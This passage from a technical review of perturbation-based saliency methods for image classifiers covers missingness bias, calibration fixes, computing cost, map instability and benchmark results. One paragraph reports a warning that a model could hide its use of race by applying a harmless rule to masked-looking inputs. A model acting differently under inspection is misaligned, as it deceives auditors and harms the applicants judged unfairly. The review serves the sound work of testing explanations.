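Masked images stop being unusual if the network sees them during training. Jain and colleagues retrained both their networks, a ResNet and a transformer, with half of the patches removed at random. This made the ResNet's predictions much more stable under masking but hardly changed the transformer's behaviour. After retraining, the ResNet's LIME maps also clearly outperformed random ones.

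The main objection to retraining on masked images is that the explanation then describes a different model. Suppose a network trained on intact pictures recognises the sheep in the four-cell example only from cell A. If random masks hide A in half of the training pictures, retraining strongly favours using B as well. The retrained network's map would mark both cells, although the original network ignored B. Such changes probably do happen, since Carter and colleagues found larger sufficient subsets when random pixels were dropped during training.

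This objection does not apply if the retrained network is also the one in use. Someone who plans to explain a network can therefore train it on masked images from the start and check whether this lowers its accuracy.

### Correcting the output

A less drastic remedy leaves the network alone and adjusts its output. MCal, the method of Sridhar and colleagues, applies a linear correction to the list of logits z:

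corrected logits = W·z + b

MCal corrects the network's answer for a masked input, using parameters W and b chosen so that the corrected answer matches the original answer for the intact input. The best version uses a separate correction for each masking level. MCal often reduced missingness bias as much as retraining the network or changing its design, and sometimes more. On brain scans, it also helped LIME and the Shapley-value method SHAP find features that were enough to preserve the prediction.

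This correction can change the network's decisions. If a masked scan has logits of 1 for "tumour" and 3 for "healthy", adding 3 to the first changes the answer from "healthy" to "tumour". The correction also rewards reproducing the original answer even when the mask has hidden all the evidence for it. The underlying network stays the same, but the explanation describes the network with the correction applied.

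Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, propose a more conservative correction, ReCalX. It divides all the logits by a number T, which it learns separately for each masking level. With T = 2, the logits in the example become 0.5 and 1.5, and the probability of "healthy" falls from 0.88 to 0.73. The order of the categories never changes, so ReCalX can correct excessive confidence without altering any decision, but it can't undo a drift towards the wrong category.

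Decker and colleagues also show how the side effects of masking distort importance values. They define the predictive power of a set of features as the fall in the network's average error when those features become visible, starting from a fully hidden input. If cross-entropy measures the error, this equals

baseline bias + information − calibration error

The middle term is the information the network's output provides about the correct answer when only the chosen features are visible. The baseline bias measures how far the network's output for a fully hidden input is from the true category frequencies. The calibration error measures how unreliable the network's probabilities are when only those features are visible.

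Suppose half of all patients have a tumour, but the network gives "healthy" a probability of 0.9 when every feature is hidden. Its average error is then about 1.20. If showing an irrelevant feature changes that probability to 0.5, the error falls to 0.69, and the feature gets a predictive power of 0.51 even though it provides no information about the patient.

This result concerns averages over many inputs. The paper also gives a bound for individual maps, but it's too loose to be useful. At 95% confidence, the bound on the average squared error is at least 4.9, but that error can't exceed 4 for Shapley values of a probability. The evidence that ReCalX improves maps therefore comes from experiments. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports that the corrected maps agreed better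 with human perception and the positions of objects. This agreement is a good sign only if the network relied on the objects.

### When odd behaviour is worth explaining

Chang and colleagues consider any explanation based on unnatural inputs unsatisfactory, because a classifier's behaviour on them is ill-defined. One can reply that a network produces a definite output for every input, so if adding a few black squares to an image changes the prediction from "flatworm" to "crossword puzzle", the change is part of how the network behaves.

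The reply is correct, and it matters when we want to know how the network behaves on damaged or incomplete images. A camera may have dirt on its lens, a scan may have a missing strip, and an attacker may put a sticker on a road sign. For someone deciding whether to use the network under such conditions, missingness bias is a finding rather than an error. The reply also holds for the claim that a few scattered pixels can be enough for the network to give a confident answer.

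Most saliency maps are supposed to show what the network relied on in the intact picture, but the network may process masked pictures differently. Sridhar and colleagues warn that people could exploit this to hide a model's use of race or gender. For example, a model could use race to judge ordinary applicants and a harmless rule for any input that looks masked. A perturbation method would accurately describe the harmless rule but miss how the model judges real applicants.

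### Separating evidence from fragility

Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, tries to separate the two kinds of response instead of preventing one of them. The method starts with a pair of inputs that differ in one respect, such as the same dog on two backgrounds. It reveals both gradually, starting from the same uninformative picture, and records the difference between their scores at each step. The final difference, with both inputs fully visible, determines how to label the earlier ones:

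- If the final difference is at least as large as a chosen threshold, earlier differences in the same direction count as *evidence* and those in the opposite direction as *contradiction*.
- If the final difference is below the threshold, all the differences count as *fragility*.

Suppose the differences at four steps are 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.05. The average evidence is (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4)/4 = 0.225 and the average contradiction is 0.1/4 = 0.025. If the last difference were 0.01 instead, the whole response would count as fragility, with an average of about 0.15. The method divides the usual measurement into evidence, contradiction and fragility, which always add up to the average size of the response.

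One of You's tests used networks trained to react to floor colour in partly revealed pictures but not in complete ones. The fragility value closely tracked how often changing the floor colour changed their predictions. A larger test ran 72 models on photographs with swapped backgrounds. Among cases with nearly the same total response, the largest of the three components matched the independently measured behaviour 96.4% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the total alone. The 35.0% is close to chance for three options because the test deliberately made the totals similar. In another comparison, changing only how the pictures were revealed increased the total response by almost 80%. Evidence barely changed, while fragility more than quadrupled.

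DECAF depends on the final pair being natural. Pairs made by exchanging backgrounds nearly meet this condition. But if one input is the original with a grey square on it, the final difference includes the square's side effect, which DECAF would count as evidence.

You also cautions that fragility does not identify a cause. It may come from unnatural inputs, poorly calibrated probabilities or a case close to the boundary between two categories. Redundant evidence can produce it too. In the four-cell picture where either sheep is enough, hiding A makes no difference when everything else is visible, but it changes the score by 0.8 when B is hidden. DECAF would label this response fragility, even though A contains a real sheep that the network can recognise.

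## Computing cost and sensitivity to settings

More natural fillers can make an explanation much slower to compute. The inpainter that Agarwal and Nguyen used takes 0.2 seconds to fill a 512 × 512 picture on a graphics processor, and 1.5 seconds without one. Their sliding window has 4,356 positions, so the fillers for one map would take about 15 minutes with a graphics processor or almost two hours without one. Even with a plain grey filler, which takes almost no time, the time needed to compute a map varies widely between methods.

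### The cost of one map

The table shows how much computation each method needs for one 224 × 224 image at the published settings given in earlier sections. A forward pass is one call to the model. Methods that optimise a mask also run a backward pass after each forward pass to compute the gradient. An asterisk marks figures calculated from published settings.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Steps that must run in order |
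|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, 64 pixels, stride 8 | 441* | 0 | 1 |
| Sliding window, 29 pixels, stride 3 | 4,356* | 0 | 1 |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Meaningful perturbation | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Extremal perturbation, one area | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Extremal perturbation, six areas | 9,600* | 9,600* | 1,600 |
| Trained explainer | 1 (through the explainer) | 0 | 1 |

The last row leaves out the training, for which Dabkowski and Gal used 250,000 photographs.

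Sliding windows and RISE fix all their masks before the first call, so the calls can run in any order or all at once. Sarpong and Commey call RISE "embarrassingly parallel", a programmers' term for work that splits into independent pieces. The steps of optimising a mask must run in order, because each starts from the mask that the previous step produced. Only the searches for the six areas of an extremal perturbation are independent and can run in parallel.

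On a processor that takes one picture at a time, meaningful perturbation, with 300 steps, is much faster than RISE, with 8,000 masks. If a graphics processor can take 100 pictures at a time, RISE needs only 80 batches, while meaningful perturbation still needs 300 steps. A batch of 100 takes longer than a single picture, but a single picture leaves much of a large processor idle.

### Measured run times

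Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, timed several methods on an RTX 3090 graphics card, using the largest batches that fitted. Extremal perturbation took 33.50 seconds per map and RISE took 6.34. At the settings in the table, extremal perturbation needs only a fifth more forward passes than RISE with 8,000 masks, so most of the difference probably comes from the backward passes and from having to finish each step before starting the next. Optimisation need not be slow, since Zhang and McMillan's own method, FEI, optimises a set of nested masks and took 1.58 seconds.

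Karimzadeh and colleagues used the same type of card but measured only 6.08 seconds for extremal perturbation. The number of areas may explain the difference, since six searches of 6.08 seconds each would take about 36 seconds. A run time is hard to interpret without knowing the settings used. In the same test, integrated gradients took 0.099 seconds, and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, took 0.020 seconds, making it about 300 times faster than extremal perturbation.

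Running time also depends on the software. *FAME* (2026) compares methods for explaining face recognition on 700 pairs of photographs, and runs them all sequentially because existing implementations are not parallel. Run this way, its own method with 500 optimisation steps was much faster than CorrRISE, a random-mask method. This is a fair test of the available code, but it removes the main advantage of random masks, which is that they can be evaluated in parallel.

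Published warnings about computing time can also be hard to apply to current hardware. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, write that hiding one pixel at a time can take several hours per image. Novello and colleagues made 1,536 calls in 1.7 seconds, or about 1.1 milliseconds each. At that speed, the 50,176 calls for a 224 × 224 picture would take under a minute. The longer estimate probably assumes larger pictures, slower hardware or no batching. Stefani and colleagues add that masking patches divides the number of calls by the area of the patch, but this holds only if the patches don't overlap. A 10-pixel window that moves one pixel at a time across a 224 × 224 picture still has 46,225 positions.

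### Slides, videos and paid models

A microscope slide image can have a billion pixels, or about 20,000 tiles of 224 × 224 pixels. If RISE ran a classifier on every tile for each of 8,000 masks, it would need about 160 million passes, which would take two days at 1.1 milliseconds each. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* nevertheless identifies a use for perturbation methods on slides, because they also work on commercial models whose internals the vendor keeps secret.

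Someone with access to the model can often avoid most of this work. Many slide classifiers first summarise each tile as a list of numbers and then combine the lists. If every mask hides whole tiles, the program can compute the lists once and rerun only the combining step for each mask. The map then can't show anything smaller than a tile.

Petsiuk and colleagues left video to future work. In a 16-frame clip, a window that covers four frames at a time has four positions in time for each position in the picture. For the sliding window in the table that needs less computing, this makes 4 × 441 = 1,764 calls, each of which processes all 16 frames. The gradient shortcut of Uchiyama and colleagues avoids most of these calls but may be less accurate.

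When a vision-language model is available only through a paid interface, every call costs money and gradients are usually unavailable. If each call costs half a cent, an attribution map costs about $2.20 with 441 calls and $40 with 8,000. If the service also accepts only 60 calls a minute, the 8,000 calls take over two hours, even if the method can run them in parallel. The sampling schemes that need only a few hundred calls are therefore most valuable for these models.

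Some services return only the text of an answer, without its probability. To estimate the probability for one masked picture, the user has to repeat the question. If the true value is 0.5, 25 answers give an estimate with a standard error of 0.1, so a sliding window needs 25 times as many queries and still misses small drops in probability. RISE can work with one answer per mask, as Bubbles does with people, because it averages over many masks. The map will be noisier than one made from probabilities.

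### When a trained explainer pays off

Let T be the cost of training an explainer, c the cost of a map from the method it would replace, and e the cost of one pass through the explainer. Training pays off after

number of maps = T / (c − e)

A rough estimate for an explainer like Dabkowski and Gal's needs three assumptions. A forward and a backward pass together cost as much as three model calls. The explainer is as large as the classifier. Each training picture requires one such pair of passes through the explainer and two through the classifier, one with the marked region visible and one with it hidden. That makes nine calls per picture, or 2.25 million for one round through 250,000 pictures. The last two columns are arithmetic on these assumptions:

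| Method replaced | Cost per map, in calls | Maps to break even, one round | Maps to break even, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, 441 positions | 441 | 5,100 | 51,000 |
| Meaningful perturbation | 900 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| RISE, 8,000 masks | 8,000 | 280 | 2,800 |
| Extremal perturbation, six areas | 28,800 | 78 | 780 |

The measured break-even points for AHA, about 1,190 and 14,000 maps, are in the same range. Training an explainer makes little sense for examining a few dozen surprising predictions, but it may well be worthwhile for a service that shows a map with every prediction.

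The number of explanations needed to make up for the training time also depends on which method the amortized one is compared with. In the comparison by Chuang and colleagues on tabular data, the amortized method saved almost a second per explanation over ordinary sampling, so it would make up for an hour of training after about 3,600 explanations. SHEAR, a faster method that works on each input separately, took 0.0141 seconds per explanation and had a lower error than either. Compared with SHEAR, the amortized method would need about 258,000 explanations to make up for an hour of training.

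The need for training images can be a bigger obstacle than the computation. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) describes this kind of explainer as infeasible for small datasets. Phang and colleagues managed with ten images per category, but that is still 10,000 images for ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

### How much the maps change

Cost matters more because one map per picture may not be enough. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested how much maps change when the user changes a single setting. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that four classifiers recognised correctly. Two of the classifiers were ordinary versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and the other two were "robust" versions, trained to resist adversarial images.

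For each photograph, they compared a reference map with maps made at other settings. One of their measures was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 if they are identical. The averages were:

| Setting changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust GoogLeNet | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
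| Sliding window, from 29 pixels to 5, 17, 41 or 53 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| LIME, random seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful perturbation, random seed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

A *random seed* is the number a program uses to generate its random choices. Changing it should not change a reliable map, but it changed LIME's maps about as much as a large change in window size changed the sliding window's maps on GoogLeNet. Bansal and colleagues started meaningful perturbation from random masks instead of the usual central circle, because they thought the circle favoured photographs with a central object.

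The value of 0.82 for ResNet-50 may overstate the sliding window's consistency. If hiding a small window barely changes the score, the map is almost blank, and two almost blank maps are very similar. Bansal and colleagues got blank maps when they used windows of 5, 17 and 29 pixels on a picture of a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a plain background.

Changing the window's width by even one pixel affected how well the maps located objects. For ResNet-50, the localisation error averaged 0.46, and its standard deviation across the three widths tested averaged 0.12 per photograph. If each photograph is scored as right or wrong, as is usual, the score changed for between a fifth and a quarter of them.

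The robust classifiers gave much more stable maps with meaningful perturbation. On one photograph of a couch, the search settled after about ten steps for the robust ResNet, while for the ordinary one the mask was still switching between clean and noisy after 400. The published limit of 300 steps is therefore somewhat arbitrary. The robust ResNet was less accurate, however, classifying 56.3% of ImageNet validation photographs correctly, compared with 75.6% for the ordinary one. Robust training also didn't consistently help the sliding window or LIME, perhaps because it protects against small changes to pixels, not against missing regions.

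### Sample counts, fillers and averages

LIME's maps also changed when Bansal and colleagues increased the number of masked pictures from 500 to 1,000. A later experiment by Agarwal and Nguyen suggests that the maps' stability depends on the number of masked pictures per region. With 500 masked pictures, the similarity between LIME maps made from different random sets was 0.55 when the picture had 50 regions, but only 0.16 when it had 150, so the more detailed maps were mostly noise.

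There is less evidence on fillers. Bansal and colleagues varied only the blur strength in meaningful perturbation, using widths of 5, 10 and 30 pixels. Stronger blur made the maps noisier and sparser for the ordinary ResNet but smoother and more compact for the robust one, so no single width is best for every network.

Agarwal and Nguyen tested whether inpainting made maps less sensitive to other settings. On 1,000 photographs, it raised the similarity between LIME maps with 150 regions from 0.16 to 0.37, and between sliding-window maps of different sizes from 0.70 to 0.78. But the rank correlation between the sliding-window maps fell from 0.40 to 0.32, so the order of the pixels did not become more stable. Neither study measured how much a map changes when the user switches from one kind of filler to another. The closest evidence comes from Jain and colleagues, who tested eight colours and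 found that a ResNet's maps for different colours agreed barely more than random ones.

Benchmark averages hide much of this instability. Changing LIME's number of regions moved its average insertion score about 130 times as much as changing the seed did. For meaningful perturbation, the number of steps had 74 times the effect of the seed, and the blur about 17 times. As with RISE, the seed's effects on individual photographs largely cancel out in an average, so the seed can matter for a single photograph even when the average moves little. A change in the number of regions tends to push many scores the same way.

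### A procedure for reporting a map

These results suggest a routine for anyone who wants to draw a conclusion from the map of a single picture:

1. Choose three sizes before looking at any map, such as half the usual window or grid cell, the usual size and twice that size.
2. Use several seeds at each size. A plain sliding window has no random choices and needs only one run. With RISE, the extra seeds are free, because 8,000 masks can form four groups of 2,000. The average of the four maps is the usual map, and half the standard deviation between them estimates its sampling error at each pixel.
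3. Repeat everything with a second filler, because maps that share a filler also share its side effects.
4. Mark the highest-ranked tenth of the pixels in each map, and count how many maps include each pixel. Ranks are easier to compare than raw values, which change with the size of the window.
5. Publish the counts next to the map, with all the settings, the largest drop in score and the lowest similarity between any two maps.

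Testing RISE with three sizes and two fillers takes 6 × 8,000 = 48,000 calls, or just under a minute at 1.1 milliseconds each. An optimised mask takes longer because every new seed requires a new search.

A region that stays in the top tenth across nearly all sizes, seeds and fillers reflects how the network responds to masking. A region that appears with some seeds but not others is probably noise. If a region appears only with large windows, but with every seed and both fillers, it may be too big for small windows to hide, like the large tennis ball. The report should then give the sizes at which the region appeared, and the user can cover the whole region and run the network once more.

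## Tests of whether the maps are right

A region can stay in the top tenth with every size, seed and filler and still be wrong if all those settings share a fault. Detecting such a fault requires a test independent of the method that made the map. Researchers have tested maps by removing pixels in the order a map ranks them, training new networks on the damaged pictures, comparing maps with outlines drawn by people, and building artificial pictures in which they control the evidence.

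### Deletion and insertion scores

Deletion and insertion tests also mask the picture, so the side effects of masking can distort the test as well as the map. Suppose either sheep in the four-cell picture is enough, but a black square over the empty cell D makes the picture look like a crossword puzzle and lowers the score to 0.1 whatever else is visible. Hiding one cell at a time with black gives D a value of 0.8 and the other cells zero. If the deletion test also uses black, removing the cells in the order D, A, B, C gives an area of 0.2, better than the 0.4 for a map that ranks the two sheep first. With a neutral filler, the same two maps would get 0.6 and 0.4, so the map that ranks the sheep first would do better.

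The choice of filler in the RISE paper shows how hard this is to avoid. Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a blurred picture because sharp-edged pieces on a plain background can look like new objects, and because blur gives every method a higher score. For deletion they use a constant colour because they want to fool the classifier as quickly as possible, and blurring small regions doesn't do that. But a filler such as the black square can fool a classifier quickly without removing much evidence.

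The deletion test can be unfair even when it uses the same filler for every method. RISE finds important pixels by replacing others with a constant colour, which is also how the test deletes pixels. Grad-CAM never masks the image, so the filler can't influence its maps.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, try to separate lost evidence from the strange look of a damaged picture by training new networks on damaged pictures. Their procedure is called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

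1. Make a map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each picture, for example the top 30%, with a constant value.
3. Train a new network on the altered training pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
4. Repeat for other percentages. The more accuracy falls, the better the map.

The new network was trained on inputs with parts removed, so the missing parts should no longer disrupt its predictions. In a test on artificial data, accuracy after retraining stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone, when the removal reached the informative ones.

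ROAR's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Hooker and colleagues train five networks for each method and percentage. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used only three, but with eight methods and five percentages this still made 120 networks, so the comparison covered CIFAR-10 and not ImageNet. Perturbation methods add more computation because ROAR needs a map for every training picture. With 8,000 masks for each of ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, RISE would need about 10 billion model calls, which would take four months at 1.1 milliseconds each.

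ROAR can also miss the importance of redundant evidence, since Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. As with any retraining on masked pictures, the new network may also learn to use evidence that the original ignored. ROAR therefore tests whether a new network can classify pictures without the marked pixels, not whether the original network used them. If the original recognised sheep only from cell A and the new one switches to B, a map that correctly marks A does no better than one that marks an empty cell.

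*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports one of the few ROAR results for an optimised mask, using CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients and two other methods, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Extremal perturbation and Grad-CAM did much better, and slightly beat the paper's own method, InputIBA. The researchers suspected that smooth maps had an advantage, so they smoothed the InputIBA maps, and the difference almost disappeared. Extremal perturbation's small lead over InputIBA is therefore little reason to think it is better at finding the right evidence.

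### Class information in the shape of the mask

Retraining creates a new problem, because the new network can learn from the holes. Rong and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse this with information theory. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the picture after removal and filling. The information about the class in the filled picture is then

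I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term on the right is the information the filled picture adds for someone who already knows the mask. The second is the information in the mask alone. The last, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is the information the mask would still add for someone who has seen the filled picture. Filling the holes with a constant colour makes them easy to see, so the picture already reveals the mask and the mitigator is close to zero. Almost everything the mask reveals then counts towards the test result.

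If the masks alone supply 3 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten classes and the mitigator is zero, the filled pictures must contain at least 3 bits of information about the class, even if every decisive pixel has been removed. For example, if a map traces a bird exactly, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a new network may recognise the species from that shape. The network's accuracy then stays high, so the test can rank a correct map below a vague one.

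Rong and colleagues found that this happens in practice. When they filled real pictures with the average colour, the masks alone contained almost as much class information as the filled pictures. They conclude that the leak affects many earlier evaluations with a fixed filler, including the deletion test in the RISE paper. This criticism is weaker for the deletion test than for ROAR, because the deletion test's classifier never trains on masked pictures and can only respond to shapes it already associates with a class.

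Their alternative, ROAD (Remove and Debias), fills each missing pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the removal harder to detect. It also avoids the retraining. EVAL-X, the predictor trained on random masks, addresses the same leak.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR and ROAD are both biased towards blurry maps, even though ROAD hides the holes left by removed pixels. This is probably because using a blurry map removes solid blocks, while using a detailed one removes scattered pixels whose neighbours carry nearly the same information. RISE maps are blurry by design, so they should benefit from this bias whether or not they mark the right evidence.

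### Agreement with people

The pointing game needs no filler, but it compares a map with a person's opinion of where the object is. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the network recognises the car partly from the road, a map that correctly peaks on the road counts as a miss. A program that finds the main object without running the classifier would also score very well.

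The test is also easy to pass when objects are large. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, used 1,000 photographs in which the box around the object covered 59% of the picture on average. A random point fell inside the box 61% of the time, and eight of the 11 methods they tried on a ResNet-50 scored at least 92%. For the gradient-based methods only, they also measured how much of each map's total weight fell inside the object's exact outline. None of these methods exceeded 60%, compared with 18% for a random map. This stricter test did not include occlusion or RISE, so it does not rank them.

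Stefani and colleagues compare saliency maps with recordings of where people looked in pictures of birds, chest X-rays and faces, and treat the recordings as the ground truth. This is a reasonable way to study whether networks and people use similar regions. But if a map and the recordings disagree, even human data this detailed can't show whether the map is wrong or the network uses different evidence from people.

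### Pictures with a known answer

Researchers can plant a clue in a network's training data to test whether the network relies on it. In one study, researchers trained networks to recognise shapes in artificial scenes where the wall colour usually matched the correct answer. A network could learn the shape, the wall colour or both. If it relies on the wall colour, its accuracy falls when the link is reversed in the test pictures.

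This check is necessary because networks do not always learn the patterns that experimenters plant in the data. In You's experiments with tabular data, a feature's effect reversed in certain situations, but some models learned to ignore the feature in those situations. Using a formula as the model removes this doubt. In time-series tests that did this, Dynamask's optimised masks recovered more of the important inputs than occlusion did.

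*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) applies the idea of controlled evidence to pictures. It contains 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures of 50 invented bird species, each defined by its beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Because the pictures are computer-generated, the program can redraw a bird without its beak, leaving no hole to fill. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one never turns it into another species. The change in the network's score measures that part's importance, and a good map should rank the parts in the same order.

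You compared several methods on FunnyBirds and on ImageNet photographs divided into 16 patches. In the ImageNet test, the true ranking came from deleting one patch at a time. The table gives the average rank correlation with the measured effects, over a ResNet-50, a VGG-16 and a vision transformer:

| Method | FunnyBirds parts | ImageNet patches |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding one part or patch at a time | 0.324 | 0.371 |
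| RISE, 512 masks | 0.302 | 0.179 |
| KernelSHAP, 512 masks | 0.299 | 0.447 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.271 | 0.242 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.197 | 0.341 |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from random masks, and DeepLIFT traces differences from a reference input back through the network. All the FunnyBirds correlations are low. For example, if five parts are numbered from most to least important, a map that orders them 2, 4, 1, 5, 3 gets a correlation of 0.3.

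The three perturbation methods lead on FunnyBirds. On ImageNet, KernelSHAP comes first and RISE last. The paper lists KernelSHAP separately because it hides patches exactly as the ImageNet test does. KernelSHAP loses its lead on FunnyBirds, where the test alters the bird differently. This is direct evidence that a test can favour a method whose masks resemble the test's own.

RISE used 512 masks instead of the usual 4,000 to 8,000, so the comparison may understate its performance. The 0.371 for hiding one patch at a time is surprisingly low, given that the test deletes the same patches. One possible reason is that this measurement ignores whether the score rose or fell.

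### The August 2026 benchmark

Most comparisons of these methods used convolutional networks. Nishankar and colleagues wanted to know whether the results also hold for transformers, so they tested 13 methods on eight networks, from a ResNet-50 to an EfficientViT, a transformer with a cheaper form of attention. All the networks received the same 1,000 photographs. Averaging the published results over the eight networks gives:

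| Method | Pointing game | Faithfulness estimate | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.84 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 11.0 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.87 | −0.07 | 1.78 | 1.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.87 | −0.04 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.14 | 1.15 | 0.03 |

The faithfulness estimate hides groups of pixels and checks whether the network's score drops most when the hidden pixels have high values in the map. Max-sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the picture changes slightly. SmoothGrad makes a map by averaging the gradients of several noisy copies of the picture. A different method scores best in each column of the table.

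RISE's maps were the most stable, but two things may have helped. The researchers fixed the random seed, which removes the sampling error that makes RISE maps differ from run to run. RISE maps also have a high background value, which hardly changes when the picture does. The benchmark takes the absolute value of every map, which puts occlusion at a disadvantage because a region that raises the score when hidden then looks like evidence for the category.

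Another measure, faithfulness correlation, could not distinguish the methods. It replaces 224 pixels at a time, repeats this 20 times per picture, and correlates the changes in score with the map's values for those pixels. The average correlation for every method and network lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while the correlations for single pictures had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25. Twenty pairs of unrelated numbers give correlations with a standard deviation of about 1/√19, or 0.23, so the results look like pure noise. The 224 pixels are less than half a percent of the picture, and replacing so few probably changes the score too little to measure.

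The pointing game was more informative on the two EfficientViT networks. Grad-CAM scored 0.70 and 0.55, and the second score is worse than a random point would get. Occlusion scored 0.96 and 0.88, and RISE scored 0.92 and 0.78. If the networks had relied mainly on the background, occlusion should have highlighted it too, so the problem is probably with Grad-CAM. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that EfficientViT's form of attention spreads information over the whole feature map, so a location in the feature map no longer corresponds to the same location in the picture.

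Rankings of the methods carried over poorly from one network to another. The correlation between two networks' pointing-game rankings averaged 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), and was only 0.17 between the ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT. Eight networks are too few to separate methods with similar ranks, and the networks also differ in size, so some of the differences between them may not come from their design.

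### The May 2026 industrial audit

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested attribution maps for networks that inspect products. Their main dataset consists of silicon wafer maps, small pictures that show which chips on a wafer failed. The networks sort these pictures into nine patterns, such as a ring or a scratch. The study matched the explanation method to each network's design, using Grad-CAM for three of the four networks and Attention Rollout, which follows the attention weights through all the layers, for ViT-Tiny. It also ran RISE with 4,000 masks on all four as a black-box control.

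The table gives deletion scores for 198 wafers, where lower is better:

| Network | Own method, zero as filler | RISE, zero as filler | Own method, blur as filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

RISE did much better than the other methods on every network. Removing pixels in random order gave 0.498 for ResNet18 and 0.508 for DenseNet121, so Grad-CAM did no better than chance on these two. RISE scored similarly across the networks, which suggests that the large differences between the networks' own methods came from those methods and not from the networks.

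RISE had an advantage here because its masks and the deletion test both set pixels to zero. Zero is a sensible filler for wafers because the empty background is zero, but using blur instead reversed much of the ranking, with ViT-Tiny going from best to almost worst. The blur comparison covers only the networks' own methods, so it doesn't show how much of its lead RISE would keep with blur.

Jia and colleagues repeated the audit on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of objects and materials, with outlines of any defects. Here the networks had to distinguish good items from defective ones. In each cell, the first value is for the network's own method and the second for RISE. Overlap is the intersection over union of the map and the defect:

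| Network | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Overlap with the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | **0.413** / 0.886 | 0.846 / **0.905** | 0.133 / **0.165** |
| DenseNet121 | **0.671** / 0.938 | **0.944** / 0.937 | 0.141 / **0.206** |
| Swin-Tiny | **0.509** / 0.709 | 0.909 / **0.927** | 0.102 / **0.162** |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 / **0.656** | **0.855** / 0.792 | **0.244** / 0.116 |

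RISE now loses on the deletion test for three of the four networks. Finer grids of 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 cells did not consistently help, though the researchers tried them on only 50 pictures. They suggest that pretraining on ImageNet gave the networks more varied internal features.

The filler may be a simpler explanation. For DenseNet121, removing pixels in the RISE order gave an average defect probability of about 0.94, and so did adding them back to an empty picture. The network evidently classified the item as defective almost regardless of what was hidden, perhaps because a blank patch on a metal part looks like damage. RISE can't locate the evidence if nearly every masked picture gets the same score. This explanation remains untested because the audit did not try other fillers for RISE. The audit also used one trained copy of each network and 200 defective items.

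### Where perturbation methods lead

Perturbation methods most clearly outperform rivals that depend on internal structure the network lacks or uses differently. Grad-CAM fails on one EfficientViT and on two of the wafer networks for reasons that don't affect methods that only compare inputs with outputs. Perturbation methods lose this advantage when masking itself makes the network's predictions unreliable, as may have happened on MVTec. On ordinary convolutional networks, Grad-CAM points at objects at least as well as occlusion and RISE in the August benchmark, and takes a small fraction of the time.

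Different tests often rank the same maps differently. For all four networks on MVTec, the method with the better deletion score produced maps that overlapped less with the defect. The deletion and insertion scores also favored different methods for three of the four networks. For ResNet18, an engineer would therefore choose RISE to locate the defect, but Grad-CAM to find which pixels to blank out to change the network's answer.
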